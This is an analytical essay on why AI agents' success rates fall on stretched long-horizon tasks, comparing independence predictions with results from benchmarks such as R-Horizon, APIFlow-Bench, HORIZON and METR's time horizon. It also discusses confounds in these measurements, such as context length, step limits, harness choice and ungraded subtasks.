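The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considers close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. His curve fits METR's results about as well as METR's own and has one adjustable number instead of two, though he had not compared the fits with a formal statistical test.

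The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. They may have been better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also offers the less interesting explanation that the graph combines people of different ability. Suppose half of them never fail and the other half have a half-life of one hour. Together they succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks, which is more than the 56% (75% squared) that a constant failure rate would predict. Combining tasks of different difficulty can flatten an agent's curve in the same way.

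METR did not build its long tasks out of its short ones, so Ord's model can't show whether a particular long task is harder than its parts. The model describes how success varies across a mixed collection of tasks, and Ord says it may not hold for other collections.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between -99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99%, about half of the runs would still have been free of mistakes after 68 turns, so accuracy must have fallen.

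To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse than on turn 1, probably because the history was longer. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more mistakes. The largest models had almost no trouble with a long, correct history, but they were still less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

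This experiment is good evidence that a model's own mistakes can cause later ones, because the researchers decided which histories contained errors, but the finding may not apply to every agent. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a version that required all the additions in one reply, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that works out to roughly one mistake per 10,000 steps.

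Mistakes also cluster in the real runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. Those mistakes weren't randomly assigned, so a difficult stretch of the task may have caused several of them without one leading to another.

Clustering matters most when an agent has a chance to recover. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents went on to solve the task after a first mistake in 30.5% of runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues show how much recovery can help with a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run for good. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why pⁿ can be far too pessimistic when mistakes are reversible.

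### How correlated errors affect joint success

If one mistake makes another more likely, it may seem obvious that long tasks must fail more often than the independence prediction implies. For two steps, A and B, the exact relation is

P(A and B succeed) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A positive covariance therefore makes it more likely that both succeed, if each step's success rate stays the same.

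Suppose an agent gets step A right 90% of the time. It gets step B right 90% of the time if it got A right, and 50% if it didn't, so its overall rate on B is 86%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.9 × 0.86 = 77%, but the agent gets both steps right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs, because its mistakes on B fall disproportionately in runs that have already failed. In an extreme case, 20 steps that each fail 5% of the time always fail together. The agent then completes 95% of tasks, while multiplying the 20 success rates gives 36%.

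The joint success rate is at least the product of the steps' individual rates if success on all the earlier steps never makes the next step less likely to succeed than usual. With more than two steps, positive correlation between each pair doesn't guarantee this lower bound.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion. They correctly observe that positive correlation increases the variance in the number of failed steps, and then infer that the chance of getting every step right has an upper limit of

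exp(-εT - ρε²T(T - 1)/2)

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the chance of failure at each step, and ρε² is the covariance between any two failures. The limit is wrong even for two steps. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the covariance is 0.01, so both steps succeed 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, which is above the formula's limit of 81.1%. The extra variance means more runs with several failures and more runs with none.

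Their experiment doesn't support the conclusion either. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. In one example, they treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on the long ones, and its actual rate was 22.2%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. For Mistral 24B, the predicted rate was 30% and the actual rate was 62.6%.

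The short and long tasks were also different tasks, so a gap in either direction might only mean that one group was harder per minute of human work. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even one subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They treat this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the long tasks were harder at the start.

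A confused agent may still tend to stay confused, which helps to explain why failed runs go so badly wrong and why agents seldom recover. But joint success falls below the prediction because the agent becomes less accurate before it has made any mistakes. For example, Sinha and colleagues' smaller models became less accurate as the record of their work grew longer, even when that record was correct.

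### Linked mathematics problems

*R-Horizon* directly compared chains of mathematics problems with the individual problems in them. It used problems with whole-number answers and had a model find a number in each that was essential to solving it. It then replaced that number with a value calculated from the previous problem's answer.

In one chain, the model first has to count the starting positions from which the second player can win a game, and the correct answer is 809. The next problem is about a woman who walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. Her morning takes four hours in the original problem, and the linked version replaces the four with the first answer minus 805. A model that solves the first problem therefore faces the original walking problem plus one subtraction.

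A chain counts as correct only if every answer is right. The table compares several results with the independence prediction, calculated from the average success rate on single problems. The 2024 and 2025 problems come from the AIME school competition, and MATH500 is a set of easier problems.

| Model and problems | Single problems | Problems in chain | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
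| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

The third row is an exception, because the model almost reached the prediction. A speculative explanation is that the model may have seen the 2024 problems in training, since they had been public for longer. The researchers found signs of such contamination elsewhere. Models sometimes solved the last problem in a chain after getting an earlier one wrong, even though that mistake should have left them with the wrong number to work from.

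The researchers sorted the failures into four types. Mistakes on individual problems increased fastest as chains grew. Mistakes in the linking arithmetic also increased but remained fairly rare. The other two types were stopping after answering only some of the problems and running out of space. Models also tended to spend too many tokens on the early problems, as Pan and colleagues had found when they put unrelated questions into one prompt.

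To test the effect of the links, the researchers gave R1-Qwen-7B the same kind of problems, still joined together but without links. Its success rate was clearly higher than on linked problems but still below the prediction, so joining the problems lowered the success rate even without links. The additional effect of the links is harder to explain, because a model that has solved every problem so far has the right number for the next one. Having to look up a value may make a problem harder to read, even when the arithmetic is trivial.

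Training can change the size of the gap. The researchers trained R1-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning on either single or linked problems, then tested it on chains of eight MATH500 problems.

| Training data | Single problems | Predicted for eight | Observed for eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% |
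| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems raised the predicted score but not the actual one. Training on chains of four closed most of the gap between the two, though it left the model slightly worse at single problems than the other kinds of training did. Training on chains of two also helped with harder single problems, raising the score on the 2024 AIME to 65.4%, compared with 57.9% after training on single problems. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how models have learned to divide their effort, which developers can change.

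### Workflows of up to 20 subtasks

APIFlow-Bench allows a similar comparison for agents because each of its subtasks also exists as a separate task. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. The models passed 92.9% of the single subtasks. In the nine simulated worlds used for the main comparison, they passed 74.4% of the chains of 20 subtasks, compared with the 41.4% predicted if subtasks failed independently.

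Combining strong and weak models, or easy and hard worlds, could have produced a gap like this, just as combining people of different ability flattens METR's human curve. Wan and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the prediction separately for each model in each world before averaging.

The nine worlds exclude two in which no model passed the 20-subtask chain. Of the 18 combinations of world and chain length that no model passed in 95 attempts, 17 were in those two worlds. In all 18, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instruction doesn't mention. A reference solution passes each one, so the tasks are possible, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether they are very hard or the instruction leaves out too much.

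Removing tasks because every model failed them raises the observed pass rate, but this can't explain the whole gap. With the two worlds included, models passed 60.9% of the 20-subtask chains. Even if the predicted pass rate for both worlds were 100%, the overall prediction would rise to only 52%.

Two of the remaining nine worlds produced most of the failures. Of the 219 failed runs, 169 left the simulated service in the right state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those were in these two worlds, where models passed only 4.2% and 17.9% of runs. The counts imply that models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains in the other seven worlds, almost the same as their overall rate on single subtasks.

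The average of 74.4% therefore combines two very different results. Length seems to have done little harm in seven worlds, but in the other two, something about the final delivery caused nearly every model to fail. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain mainly increases the chance of meeting a subtask or delivery that makes the run fail. This explanation fits the results better than a steady loss at every step, but nine worlds are too few to show how common such obstacles are.

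### Why the gaps have opposite signs

The two experiments differ in several ways that affect the comparison.

| | *R-Horizon* | APIFlow-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be right | Every answer | The final answer and state, and earlier steps on which they depend |
| How the model works | One long reply to a mathematics chain | A series of calls, with a result after each |
| Observed and predicted success | 24.6% and about 51% (DeepSeek-R1, five problems) | 74.4% and 41.4% (19 models, 20 subtasks) |

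Grading is probably the most important difference. In APIFlow-Bench, the prediction multiplies the success rates of 20 subtasks, but the grader checks only some of those subtasks. An agent also delivers only one answer at the end of a chain, whereas it must deliver an answer for every separate subtask and can fail any of them by delivering it badly.

Agents may also be able to skip some subtasks, since the median successful run used only 14 calls for 20 subtasks. A predicted success rate of 41.4% over 20 subtasks corresponds to about 95.7% for each. At that rate, an agent that needed only seven of them would succeed about 74% of the time, so skipping alone could account for the result. Nobody has shown that agents need only seven, but it wouldn't be surprising given the 14 calls.

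The two worlds that no model passed at full length also suggest this, because their graders check intermediate steps most strictly. If agents leave out the same kind of step in other worlds, they can still pass because the graders there don't check for it.

Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones in the same run. Repeated attempts at the benchmark's tasks show how strong such a correlation can be. GPT-5.4-mini passed 68.5% of its attempts across all tasks. If each attempt had independently had that chance of passing, the model would have passed all five attempts on 15% of tasks. It did so on 42.2%, because some tasks were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. Subtasks within a chain could be correlated for similar reasons, though the published results aren't enough to separate this from selective grading. Agents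 may also have learned something from one subtask that helped with the next, such as where to get a new access token.

Mathematics chains offer fewer such advantages. Every answer counts, and the model has to fit its reasoning for all the problems into one reply, usually of no more than 64,000 tokens. The limit itself probably matters little, since Pan and colleagues found that raising it made almost no difference. How a model divides its reasoning within the limit seems to matter more, and the training results support this.

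### The prediction for HORIZON's robot

Success rates on HORIZON's robot tasks fall much further below the prediction than those on most of the mathematics chains. The calculation below assumes that the shortest tasks have one subtask and each level adds another, which fits Wang, Bai and colleagues' description of breadth extension. It also assumes that the added subtasks are as easy as the original ones.

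| Assumed subtasks | GPT-5-mini predicted | GPT-5-mini observed | Claude Sonnet 4 predicted | Claude Sonnet 4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting rate) | 92.6% | (starting rate) | 96.3% |
| 2 | 86% | 40.7% | 93% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 79% | 25.9% | 89% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 74% | 7.4% | 86% | 3.7% |

The shortfall doesn't depend much on the number of subtasks. Independent failures at GPT-5-mini's starting rate would explain its 40.7% only if the second level had about 12 subtasks. The small sample probably doesn't explain the shortfall either. Even if Claude's true starting rate were only 80%, the prediction for two subtasks would be 64%, far above the 25.9% it achieved.

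Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute such drops partly to small errors that compound over dependent steps, but at these starting rates, compounding explains only a small part of the fall. The subtasks probably interfered with each other in the shared scene, and the model could not adjust its plan when they did. The added subtasks may also have been harder than the original ones, which would make the prediction too high.

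### What a gap can show

A gap combines two effects, which are easiest to separate for a task with two parts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates on the parts alone, and q₁ and q₂ the rates on the same parts inside the joined task. Then

observed - predicted = (q₁q₂ - p₁p₂) + Cov

Suppose an agent succeeds on each of two parts 90% of the time alone and 80% of the time in the joined task, where the covariance between the two successes is 0.05. It completes 0.64 + 0.05 = 69% of the joined tasks, 12 points below the predicted 81%. The drop in the parts' own success rates lowers completion by 17 points, and the positive correlation adds back five. A shortfall can therefore understate how much harder the parts have become.

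A success rate below the prediction is evidence that joining the parts created a problem, if the rates for the parts are accurate and the grader doesn't require anything extra. The parts may have become harder, or they may compete for a limited budget, so that success on one makes success on another less likely. The gap alone doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the cause was the instruction, the longer record or a shared object. It also doesn't show that the agent has reached a fixed limit, since training on linked problems can improve performance.

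A success rate above the prediction means that the parts aren't independent or don't all have to succeed. It doesn't show that the agent works better on long tasks, because a grader that ignores half the work produces the same result. A close match can also mislead, as it did on chains of two subtasks in APIFlow-Bench, where the observed and predicted rates were within 0.1 points of each other only because large differences between them in individual worlds cancelled out.

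Evaluators could grade every part of the joined task to see directly whether the parts became harder and whether successes occurred together. Wan and colleagues have published the full records of their runs, so other researchers could count how many subtasks the successful agents actually completed.

The success rates for the separate parts should also come from new runs, not from the runs used to choose the tasks. Otherwise lucky successes make the prediction too high, and the long tasks succeed less often than predicted even if joining the parts has made nothing harder.

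## What else changes when a task is stretched, and how stretched tasks compare with real long work

When evaluators stretch a task and success falls, it is tempting to conclude that the agent lacks long-horizon ability. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The task really requires the added length.
2. Nothing else about the task changed.
3. Success fell further than the agent's results on the separate parts predict.
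4. The result carries over to real work.

An evaluator can use replays and turn limits to test whether a stretched task requires its length, and the independence prediction to estimate how much the success rate should fall. The evaluator still has to rule out other causes of the fall and show that stretched tasks resemble the work people want agents to do.

Besides extending the horizon, joining web tasks in HORIZON lengthens the instruction and the record, uses up more of the step limit, and adds places where the task itself could be faulty. Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that their nested task sets make horizon length the main thing that varies, and the sets do keep the domain and scoring method the same.

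### Longer text without a longer task

The simplest way to test the effect of extra text is to add text that requires no work from the model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with short problems in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into its facts and its question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays or blank space between the two. With two small open models, they also masked this filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, and only the distance between them changed.

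Accuracy still fell with 30,000 masked tokens. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 86.1% to 66.5% on primary-school mathematics, and from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list. In a separate test with essays as filler, both small models could recite the facts and question word for word for more than 90% of problems at lengths below 15,000 tokens, so they could evidently find the facts but often failed to use them. In one example with 25,000 blank tokens, a model worked out that x₂ was 100 and then wrote that it didn't have a value for x₂.

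Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven percentage points on the mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained six. All these models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. Du and colleagues reduced the loss by having Mistral-7B recite the relevant facts first and then solve the problem from the recital alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, so much of the loss came from the surrounding text.

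Newer models may reason less when they have more to read. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer text halved it. Adding turns to a conversation also shortened it. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. An agent's record grows with every step, so the agent may reason less about the later steps of a stretched task even if they are no harder than the early ones.

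The content of the added text also affects performance. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded its questions with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or lists. Some models hardly changed, while others did much worse, particularly with English padding. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted failed actions and their error messages into an agent's record of simulated household tasks, without changing the household itself. One failed action lowered success by four to five percentage points, and three lowered it by eight to nine. An evaluator who wants to test length alone therefore needs neutral filler, preferably of several kinds.

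The effect of length is harder to isolate for agents, because more text usually means more work. When Zeng and colleagues enlarged the environment in LOCA-bench, most models made more tool calls until it reached about 96,000 tokens. After that, the number of calls levelled off, although the amount to read kept growing. Models that read more tended to do better, so part of the fall in success came from agents not reading what they needed. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a context window of only 200,000 tokens, so at 256,000 the harness had to discard older text.

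The design of *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) comes closer. After a web agent finishes one subtask, the researchers insert between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens of unrelated browsing into its record and then ask it to do another. The baseline has no insertion. However, the insertion also changes where the agent starts the second subtask. It starts on the page where the unrelated browsing ended, and may need more clicks from there.

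Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concluded instead that agents fail because of the number of steps, not the length of the text. Nine models did exercises such as tracking account balances through 2 to 32 operations. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways and measured how much the odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled.

| How the model received the operations | Odds of success after each doubling |
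|---|---|
| One per turn, with the full history | 0.64 times as high |
| One per turn, with a shortened history | 0.50 times as high |
| All in one turn | 0.67 times as high |

Shortening the history made the decline steeper, which Mittal takes as evidence against text length as the cause. But shortening it also removed some of the model's earlier working, which the model may have needed, and none of the three versions added text without adding operations. The results are good evidence that cutting an agent's record can do harm, but they don't show that a long record is harmless. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also several generations old.

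### Longer instructions and missing requirements

Furuta and colleagues' reworded web tasks showed that understanding a joined instruction is part of the difficulty. An evaluator could test the effect of instruction length by listing four errands and marking three as already done, so that the agent has to read about all four but carry out only one. If it did worse than when given that errand alone, the reason couldn't be extra steps, because it had none to carry out.

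Longer tasks are also more likely to contain mistakes by the people who write them. Suppose 3% of base tasks have a grader that checks for something the instruction doesn't mention. If an evaluator joins 20 base tasks at random, the chance that at least one has this fault is 1 - 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Success would then fall with length even for an agent that followed every instruction perfectly. The fault can be small, as in the HORIZON run that failed because the agent wrote a sentence where the grader expected the word "Canceled". A similar fault may explain why no model passed some of the chains in APIFlow-Bench.

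An oracle solution doesn't catch these faults, because its author usually knows what the grader wants. A better check is to have a skilled person attempt the task from the instruction alone. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced 13 to the stage that sets the goal, constraints and permissions. Not all 13 were caused by faults in the instruction, but no amount of skill at later steps would have prevented them.

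### Step and time limits

One HORIZON web run ended when it reached a limit of 60 steps. If the same limit applied at every extension level, it would have become tighter as the tasks grew. For example, an agent that usually takes 20 steps per base task could finish three within the limit but not four, so its success rate would collapse at the fourth level even though it could do all the work with more steps.

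An agent that reaches the step limit may have failed for another reason. In *TimeWarp* (2026), stuck web agents tended to repeat themselves or take irrelevant actions until they hit the limit of 30 steps. The HORIZON agent was also going back and forth between two pages, so another 60 steps would probably not have helped. To check whether the limit caused the failures, an evaluator can make it proportional to the intrinsic horizon, then rerun the longest tasks with a much higher limit. If the success rate hardly changes, the limit wasn't the cause.

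Time limits can also change how models rank on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the original benchmark's time limit from 90 minutes to three hours and checked progress every half hour. Of all the solutions, 42% arrived after the first hour and 21% after the second. With a one-hour limit, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, mainly because it was slow. It needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but each step took an average of 141 seconds.

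### Memory, summaries and the harness

Long runs can also trigger parts of the harness that short runs never use. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common rules for when to summarize an agent's record, either when it approaches the model's context limit or at fixed intervals. SkillHorizon's harness followed the first rule, under which only the longer versions of a task may need summaries. A sudden drop in performance at some extension level could then mean that the summaries lose important information.

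Adding a memory system doesn't necessarily help. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), a model with a memory add-on did worse than the same model without one at most lengths. The agent had to solve a puzzle in which every earlier clue mattered, and the memory systems often retrieved only some of the clues.

The harness can matter more than any of this. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two models on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that combine graphical programs with a command line.

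| Model | In Claude Code (Anthropic's harness) | In Codex CLI (OpenAI's harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% |

Each model succeeded more than twice as often in its own developer's harness. An evaluator who used only one harness would reach the wrong conclusion about which model is better at this work.

Ma and colleagues also built their own harness, in which a manager chooses one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out with a fresh record, and an auditor inspects the result. The harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score on WeaveBench from 51.8% to 80.7%. The fresh record and the auditor may each have helped, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness as one of the field's main open measurement problems.

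Harnesses can also fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by a team of agents, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then delivered a final answer that no agent had written. A longer run makes more calls to the provider, so there are more chances for this to happen. Evaluators should count such runs separately from those in which the agent made a mistake.

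### A control for text and steps

Evaluators could separate the effect of text length from the effect of step count by building four versions of each task. Two versions require 5 steps and two require 20. Within each pair, one version has a record of about 10,000 tokens and the other about 40,000.

The environment would lengthen the record of the 5-step task by adding neutral material, such as a longer page footer, to its normal output. It would keep the record of the 20-step task short by returning brief confirmations. Shortening output at the source is better than deleting it later, because deletion may remove something the agent needs. The records won't match exactly in length, since the agent's own reasoning adds text, so evaluators should also report the actual lengths.

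The table shows what several explanations predict for an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time in the base task. The numbers are illustrative and assume that mistakes are independent.

| Explanation | 5 steps, short record | 5 steps, long record | 20 steps, short record | 20 steps, long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes multiply, and nothing else changes | 86% | 86% | 54% | 54% |
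| A long record lowers success per step to 94% | 86% | 73% | 54% | 29% |
| Having many steps lowers success per step to 94% | 86% | 86% | 29% | 29% |
| The step limit stops a third of the long runs that would have succeeded | 86% | 86% | 36% | 36% |
| The longer task has an unstated requirement that agents miss half the time | 86% | 86% | 27% | 27% |

An ordinary stretching experiment includes only the first and last columns, so it would show the fall from 86% to 29% but not whether the long record or the number of steps caused it. The two middle columns make it possible to distinguish these causes.

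The last three rows have the same pattern, so comparing the four versions isn't enough to tell them apart. To do that, the evaluator would also have to raise the step limit and state every requirement. If 20-step tasks still fell short of 54% with a short record, the remaining explanation would be that the agent does worse on each step when a task has more steps, which is much closer to what people mean by a lack of long-horizon ability.

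The experiment needs a fair number of runs. A difference between 86% and 73% could easily be chance with 27 runs per version, about as many as HORIZON's robot tasks seem to have had, but it would be clear with 200.

### METR's time horizon

Even a well-controlled result might not carry over to real work. One way to check is to compare it with results on tasks that were long to begin with, rather than extended from shorter ones. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of performance on such tasks.

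METR has skilled people attempt each task. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they had up to eight hours, and METR sets the task length to the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the logarithm of the task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, not that the model works for five hours.

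Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, at about 12. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

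The individual horizon estimates are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that its collection had few very long tasks and that many of their human times were guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the human times also leave out failed attempts. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

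The growth rate is more dependable. In each of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and software in January, the new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

A task's difficulty for a model also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Stretching a task from 3 minutes of human work to 30 might greatly reduce success, whereas METR's natural tasks show almost no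 fall over the same range.

### Long workflows and freelance projects

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, from October 2026, has 77 command-line tasks in 13 fields. In one, the agent advises on buying an education company over 38 stages. In another, it repairs software that calculates heatwaves and droughts from climate data. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit.

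The best agents can already complete a good deal of long work. In runs of up to three hours at the highest reasoning setting that Li and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra solved 48.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.6% and Kimi K3 22.1%. The other 12 models each solved less than 20%.

The benchmark results also hint at whether results on automatically built tasks carry over to other tasks. Li and colleagues used a shared procedure to produce 30 of the tasks, in which the agent has to recreate a scientific or engineering program from examples of its behaviour. The other 47 are mostly workflows that people designed one by one. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of the 30 generated tasks (80%) and 13 of the other 47 (28%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18 of the generated tasks and 14 of the others. The generated tasks aren't stretched versions of short ones, so this is only indirect evidence, but GPT-6 Astra's large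 lead clearly depended on how the designers made the tasks.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer still to ordinary work, because it tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. A project counts as a success if judges consider the agent's result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

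GPT-6 Astra has a METR time horizon of about a working week but matches professionals on only about a fifth of freelance projects. These results are compatible because METR's figure comes mostly from tasks with a checkable answer, whereas a freelance client also cares how good the result looks or sounds. An agent can fall short of that standard on a short project as easily as on a long one, so the freelance index doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

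### Whether the two kinds of test agree

The most direct test of whether stretched tasks predict real work would be to run the same models on both, with the same harness and settings, and correlate the scores. Existing scores allow only a rough comparison. Three models appear in both SkillHorizon, whose workflows grow by design, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Model | SkillHorizon, all lengths | SkillHorizon, longest tasks | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
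|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 71.8% | 52.4% | At most 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.0% | 8.1% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.6% | 1.9% | 41.6% |

The three models rank in exactly the reverse order on the natural tasks. This is weak evidence against carrying results over, because three models in random order would come out reversed one time in six. The evaluators also used different harnesses, which can change GPT-5.6 Sol's SkillHorizon scores a great deal, and that model ran at a much higher reasoning setting on the terminal tasks. Still, the comparison shows that an evaluator can't infer one ranking from the other.

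### What stretching rarely adds

Stretched tasks are often harder than natural ones because one mistake in any part counts as complete failure, while a client might accept the flawed work or ask for a correction. They can also be easier, because the designer has usually already decided the goal and the parts.

Real goals are often unclear. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did badly on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Joining more tasks or inserting more steps doesn't test this kind of judgment, because the grader needs a definite answer however long the task is.

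In real work, people also have to discover what to do next. Stretched tasks usually state every part at the start, except where depth extension adds sequential depth. Results from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest that this discovery makes tasks harder. In 23 of its 77 tasks, the agent has to find and repair faults in an existing analysis. Twelve of these were solved by no model, compared with 12 of the other 54. The unsolved share was therefore more than twice as high among fault-finding tasks, although they may have been harder for other reasons too.

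The third difference is that people on long projects often have to change their own earlier work. SkillHorizon includes amendments that make finished pages out of date, but the agent is told about them. In a real project, the only sign of a mistake may be a result that doesn't fit. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs they studied contained evidence of the original error before they failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice and recover.

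Later work can also damage earlier work. In 65 runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, mainly in games and puzzles, the agent finished with a noticeably lower score than it had at the 30-minute or 60-minute check. A grader that scores only the final result would record these as ordinary failures. Evaluators could make stretched tasks require revision by having a later result contradict something the agent had produced, without telling the agent. The agent would have to notice the conflict, work out which result to trust, and redo any work that depended on the other.
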